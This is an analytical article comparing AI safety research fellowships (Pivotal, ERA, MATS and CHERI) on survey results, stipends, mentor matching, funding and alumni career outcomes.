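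The results on working in person are clearer. Fully remote fellows ended the summer with about four people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with about ten for fellows who attended in person for some or all of it. Remote fellows also expected to stay in touch with two other fellows, while those who attended in person expected to stay in touch with about five. CHERI's fellows met for a week at the start and a weekend at the end, which seems to have given them most of the social benefit of a full summer together. However, most of the partly in-person fellows were at CHERI and most of the fully in-person ones were at CERI, so other differences between the programmes may have affected the comparison.

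CHERI did somewhat worse than the other programmes surveyed on several measures. Its fellows were less committed to careers in existential risk, by about one standard deviation. Four of them became much less committed over the summer, although the fellow whose commitment rose most was also at CHERI. CHERI fellows also rated their mentors slightly lower on average. One possible reason given in the survey report is that CHERI had fewer applicants to choose from.

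Naomi Nederlof replied that this might be part of the explanation, but that CHERI had also deliberately chosen some people who knew little about existential risk. It had found most of them through Swiss university newsletters. She saw them as high-risk, high-reward candidates, because someone already committed to the field could probably get a place elsewhere.

Her reply answers the point about commitment well. If CHERI set out to admit less committed people, their lower average isn't a failure, and the programme should be judged on whether it changed their plans. The organiser of a similar fellowship at the University of Chicago, where about two-thirds of fellows were new to the subject, reported a dramatic rise in how important fellows thought the subject was. CHERI's own results went in both directions and involved very few people. The choice of fellows doesn't obviously explain the lower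 ratings for mentors.

The survey's author had been involved with CERI since September 2021 and had helped design its application process, but didn't run the programme day to day. CERI's fellows rated their summer most enjoyable, by about one point out of ten. The author also published unflattering results about CERI, including one fellow's estimate of 200 hours lost to organisational problems.

### What would have happened anyway

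The 2022 survey asked fellows what they would have done without a place. The most common answers were an internship outside the field, independent research or study, nothing related to their career, or a job elsewhere in effective altruism. So the programmes may have changed how fellows spent that summer. But fellows gave these answers after winning a place, and nobody tracked what rejected applicants did.

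The missing comparison matters more now that Pivotal admits about 3% of applicants, because people selected at that rate are likely to do well anyway. Suppose 15 of a cohort of 25 later find work in AI safety. If ten would have done so without the fellowship, it is responsible for only five of those careers. Pivotal could estimate this effect by following applicants who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place. Some of them would join ERA or MATS, a larger mentored research programme, so the comparison would measure what Pivotal adds to existing programmes rather than the value of mentored fellowships in general.

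No one has published an outside judgement of how much fellows improve as researchers. In a discussion of the 2022 results, the survey's author wrote that the question needed a measure other than fellows' own ratings, and a commenter thought that asking mentors would be the easiest place to start. Pivotal's mentors see their fellows' work every week and could compare it with that of other junior researchers, but they now also help choose their fellows, which gives them a reason to rate them generously. Reviewers who read a fellow's early and late drafts without knowing which was which would not have that incentive, but they would still find it hard to separate the fellow's progress from the mentor's corrections.

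## How does it compare with ERA and MATS?

ERA began in Cambridge in 2021, the year CHERI began in Switzerland, and until 2023 it was called CERI, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative. *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (Nandini Shiralkar, 2023) describes an eight-week summer programme for about 30 junior researchers working on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change and a few other subjects. ERA has since narrowed its main fellowship to AI, much as Pivotal did. It said it did so because its office also housed other AI safety projects, which made mentors easier to find, and because its alumni in AI had done especially well. The evidence for the alumni's success was thin: four of the six alumni whose careers ERA had written up were still working on AI safety. ERA now runs ten-week rounds and says it has supported more than 120 early-career researchers over five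 years, through conferences as well as the fellowship.

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, grew out of a trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) announced the trial in December 2021. MATS was about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. SERI's summer fellowship, which took part in the 2022 survey, was a separate programme on existential risk in general. MATS is now an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists 631 participants since late 2021, while Pivotal had 129 alumni in April 2026. MATS's summer 2026 cohort, its largest up to then, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to a programme page that Longterm Wiki preserves. MATS then added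 an autumn round as part of a move to three rounds a year.

The organisations have people in common. Räuker came to Pivotal from ERA, and MATS lists its co-executive director Ryan Kidd as an adviser to Pivotal and a co-founder of LISA.

The next rounds of all three programmes start on 18 or 19 January 2027, so a fellow can do only one that winter. The table gives Pivotal's terms for summer 2026 and, where figures are available, the other two programmes' terms for January 2027. The sterling amount for MATS assumes $1.30 to the pound.

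| | Pivotal | ERA | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 weeks (about 15 from January 2027) | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Place | London | Cambridge | Berkeley and London |
| Fellows per round | About 25 | No current figure (about 30 in 2023) | 120 in summer 2026 |
| Stipend | £6,000, or £8,000 for Senior Fellows | £10,000 | $19,200 |
| Stipend per week | £667 or £889 | £1,000 | $1,600 (about £1,230) |
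| Housing | £2,000 for fellows from outside London | Covered | Covered |
| Subjects | Technical AI safety, AI governance, AIxBio | Technical AI safety, AI governance, technical AI governance | Seven tracks, from experiments on AI models to policy and biosecurity |
| Finding a mentor | Applicants apply to named mentors | ERA matches fellows after admission | Applicants and mentors rank each other |
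| Acceptance rate | About 3% | No current figure (about 5% in 2023) | About 5–8%, by an applicant's account |
| Extension | Up to 6 months | 6 months or more, for top fellows | 6–12 months |

Pivotal's ordinary Fellows get the lowest weekly pay of the three programmes. ERA's stipend is 50% higher per week, according to its *About the Fellowship*, and ERA also pays for lodging. A Fellow in Pivotal's longer round might earn £10,000, which would match ERA's stipend, but for 15 weeks of work instead of ten. MATS has raised its pay from $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 to $6,400 in the new round.

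Two other London programmes also pay more than Pivotal. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers a salary of £12,000 for about 12 weeks, or £1,000 a week. LASR Labs offers £15,000 for 13 weeks, or about £1,150 a week, according to Larkin. Pivotal's housing payment narrows the gap, bringing a Fellow from outside London to about £889 a week and a Senior Fellow to about £1,111. GovAI covers travel to London and weekday lunches but lists no housing allowance.

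The need for a visa may decide which office an applicant chooses. MATS's *Autumn 2026* program offers J-1 visas for Berkeley but no visa support for London. ERA supports visas for Cambridge, and GovAI can sponsor three-month work visas.

### Choosing a mentor or being matched

Pivotal suggested ERA to applicants who would rather be matched with a mentor. In 2023, ERA's fellows proposed their own topics, turned them into proposals with a research manager, and then found a suitable mentor. ERA left the choice of mentor until later because it wanted to train people who could start new research agendas, and thought fellows needed the freedom to develop their own ideas and run into their limits.

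At Pivotal, the mentor largely determines the topic. Someone who already has a question that no listed mentor shares is probably better off at ERA, if it still lets fellows pursue their own questions. Pivotal gives applicants who want to work on an established researcher's problem more control over whose problem it is, because they can see the mentors listed. ERA applicants can look up previous mentors, but these change with each cohort.

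MATS divides its tracks into streams, each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. Applicants rank the streams they want, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide on offers.

Fellows' choice of project varies by MATS stream. In the autumn 2026 round, applicants to the Anthropic stream applied to all its mentors at once. The mentors pitched projects at the start of the programme, fellows had about a week to try them out, and assignments followed in the second week. Fellows in a stream on cybersecurity tests were assigned a project direction, while one biosecurity mentor gave fellows wide latitude to pick their own. An applicant who cares about independence would learn more from the stream descriptions than from comparing MATS as a whole with Pivotal.

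Applying to MATS can also take far longer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. Completing every step for one Pivotal mentor takes roughly three to five and a half hours. Much of the difference is optional, because MATS doesn't limit how many streams people can apply to, and an applicant could choose just one or two. yeedrag also found that most fellowships ask similar questions, so an applicant can reuse answers from a good MATS form elsewhere.

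The MATS acceptance rate in the table, including the 8% for that particular round, is what yeedrag had heard. Even if it is right, MATS isn't necessarily easier to get into than Pivotal, because its applicants may be stronger. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* groups programmes by how ready an applicant should be. It places Pivotal, ERA and LASR Labs among those for a first real research project, and MATS in the most advanced group. The post calls these placements "somewhat vibes based", but they fit how MATS tests applicants. Those who reach the second stage of its Empirical track, for hands-on experiments with AI models, can face a three-to-five-hour coding assessment before any mentor reads their application.

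### The balance of technical and governance work

Nearly half of the mentors Pivotal lists are in governance, and two of the three tracks ERA advertises cover it. One of MATS's seven tracks is Policy & Governance, and another, Strategy & Forecasting, covers related questions about how AI will develop. Tracks can differ greatly in size, so these counts don't show what share of fellows work on each subject.

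Computing budgets matter more to technical fellows. MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for technical projects, or $48,000 over 12 weeks, and half that for other projects. Pivotal budgeted at least £2,500 per fellow in its early 2026 round. Because the MATS figure is a maximum and Pivotal's is a minimum, actual spending may differ less than these amounts suggest. Still, someone planning to train models or run very large experiments may want to ask Pivotal what it would pay for.

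All three organisations expanded their work on biology in 2026. ERA ran a separate AIxBiosecurity fellowship from July to September, Pivotal started its biodefence programme in August, and MATS opened its first biosecurity track in September.

In December 2026, Garg, an applicant to such programmes, tried to map their subjects more systematically in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that Pivotal, MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp had published, and labelled each with its research themes to see where the field was training new researchers. Garg's reasoning is that experienced researchers offer projects on subjects they expect to matter, so the projects taken together should show what the field expects to matter.

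Project lists are convenient because they are public and show what mentors want before fellows arrive, but they are a poor guide to how many people work on each subject. The Anthropic stream at MATS pools many mentors in one application, while a single mentor elsewhere may take one fellow or none. If each counts as one entry, the analysis gives them equal weight. Some fellows also choose their project after arriving, so they may not end up studying the published topic.

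Another problem with treating the lists as bets is that a subject can have many projects simply because many senior researchers have time to supervise them, even if those researchers don't think it most needs new people. A neglected subject would have few mentors and therefore few projects, even if everyone in the field thought it important. ERA isn't among Garg's four programmes, and it would be hard to include in the same way because it finds mentors after admission.

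### Scale and extensions

In summer 2026, MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Pivotal planned for a cohort of about 25 and listed 20 mentors or pairs of mentors, which gives a similar ratio. A MATS fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and Pivotal's fellows also have weekly meetings. MATS therefore doesn't seem to offer less supervision, despite being almost five times as large. Its advantage is a wider choice of subjects and colleagues, while Pivotal's fellows can realistically get to know everyone in their cohort.

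The difference in extensions is larger. MATS extensions last six to 12 months and pay $7,680 a month, a fifth more than the main programme. A fellow who gets the full year would spend about 15 months at MATS, compared with a maximum of about eight at Pivotal under the nine-week format. The longer round in 2027 would raise that maximum to between nine and ten months if Pivotal still offers six-month extensions.

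Pivotal accepts about 90% of extension applications and MATS more than 80%. Before its summer 2026 round, MATS said that about 75% of all its fellows continue, a figure Pivotal hasn't clearly provided. If about 80% of applications succeed, about 94% of fellows must apply, so the extension is a normal second stage at MATS. ERA reserves its extensions, called Research Scholar positions, for its "top fellows". An applicant who wants a year or more of funded research therefore has the best prospects at MATS, but Pivotal's 15-week round guarantees every fellow three more weeks than the main MATS programme.

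### Grants

MATS had more funding than CHERI from the start. In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave CHERI about $45,000 for its first summer programme. Late that year, Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the first MATS cohort, more than four times as much. Of the two programmes' known grants, these are the closest in date, but they came from different funders, and MATS ran for two months while CHERI ran for six weeks.

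MATS then grew quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records about $1 million in funding for the second cohort. For the third, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and another $1,538,000 through the charity AI Safety Support. Two sets of grants for the fourth cohort, in summer 2023, came to about $1.7 million, more than four times Pivotal's grant for the following summer.

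The first four MATS cohorts had about 157 alumni, judging by the response rate to a later survey. Open Philanthropy's grants for those cohorts total about $6.5 million, or roughly $41,000 per person. The equivalent for Pivotal's 2024 round was about $26,400. These figures don't show which program gave better value, because the years differ, other donors may have contributed, and part of the MATS money may have paid for extensions.

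### What alumni do afterwards

MATS has published the most about its alumni. It reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. These include Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, credits MATS with letting the founders get to know one another before they had to commit.

An earlier survey shows how much such percentages depend on who replies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 72 people had replied, 46% of alumni from the first four cohorts. About 56 of roughly 157 alumni were therefore known to be in the field, and the true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. People who stay in the field are probably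 more likely to answer, so *Where do MATS alumni go* treats survey results as an upper limit on the programme's impact.

The meaning of "working in AI safety" also varies. MATS found that 61% of fellows who took an extension in 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and 17% had not found employment. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research and 22% were taking a PhD. So most of the 61% must have been independent researchers or PhD students, who may still have needed to find a permanent job.

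ERA's figures are older and rougher. In 2023, ERA guessed that about 80% of its alumni were doing work relevant to existential risk and about 60% were doing research directly. It based this on personal contact and "rough googling", and noted that most alumni were still studying. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* now presents individual careers, including that of a fellow who later joined GovAI and then worked on AI governance at Microsoft, but these examples don't show how typical such careers are.

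ERA's 80% and MATS's 75% are not directly comparable. ERA counted work on climate change and nuclear weapons, and efforts to bring more people into the field, while MATS counts only work on AI. ERA's alumni had finished at most about two years earlier, while some MATS alumni have had more than four years to find a job or leave the field. ERA also welcomed undergraduates exploring whether research suited them, and some of them should have decided that it didn't. Pivotal has named employers but published no comparable percentage.

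One dataset covers all three programmes using the same method. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay manually reviewed more than 600 profiles of participants in nine fellowships and recorded who had done another fellowship before or afterwards.

| Programme | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
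| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |

MATS fellows were more likely to have done another fellowship beforehand than afterwards, and the reverse was true at ERA and Pivotal. This fits the idea that ERA and Pivotal come earlier in a career. The gap between ERA and Pivotal is too small to mean much, since three or four more people at Pivotal would have closed it.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. That may be too harsh on the smaller programmes. Most MATS fellows get another six to 12 months of funded research by staying at MATS, and that wouldn't appear in the dataset as a second fellowship. A Pivotal fellow who needs the same amount of time may have to apply elsewhere.
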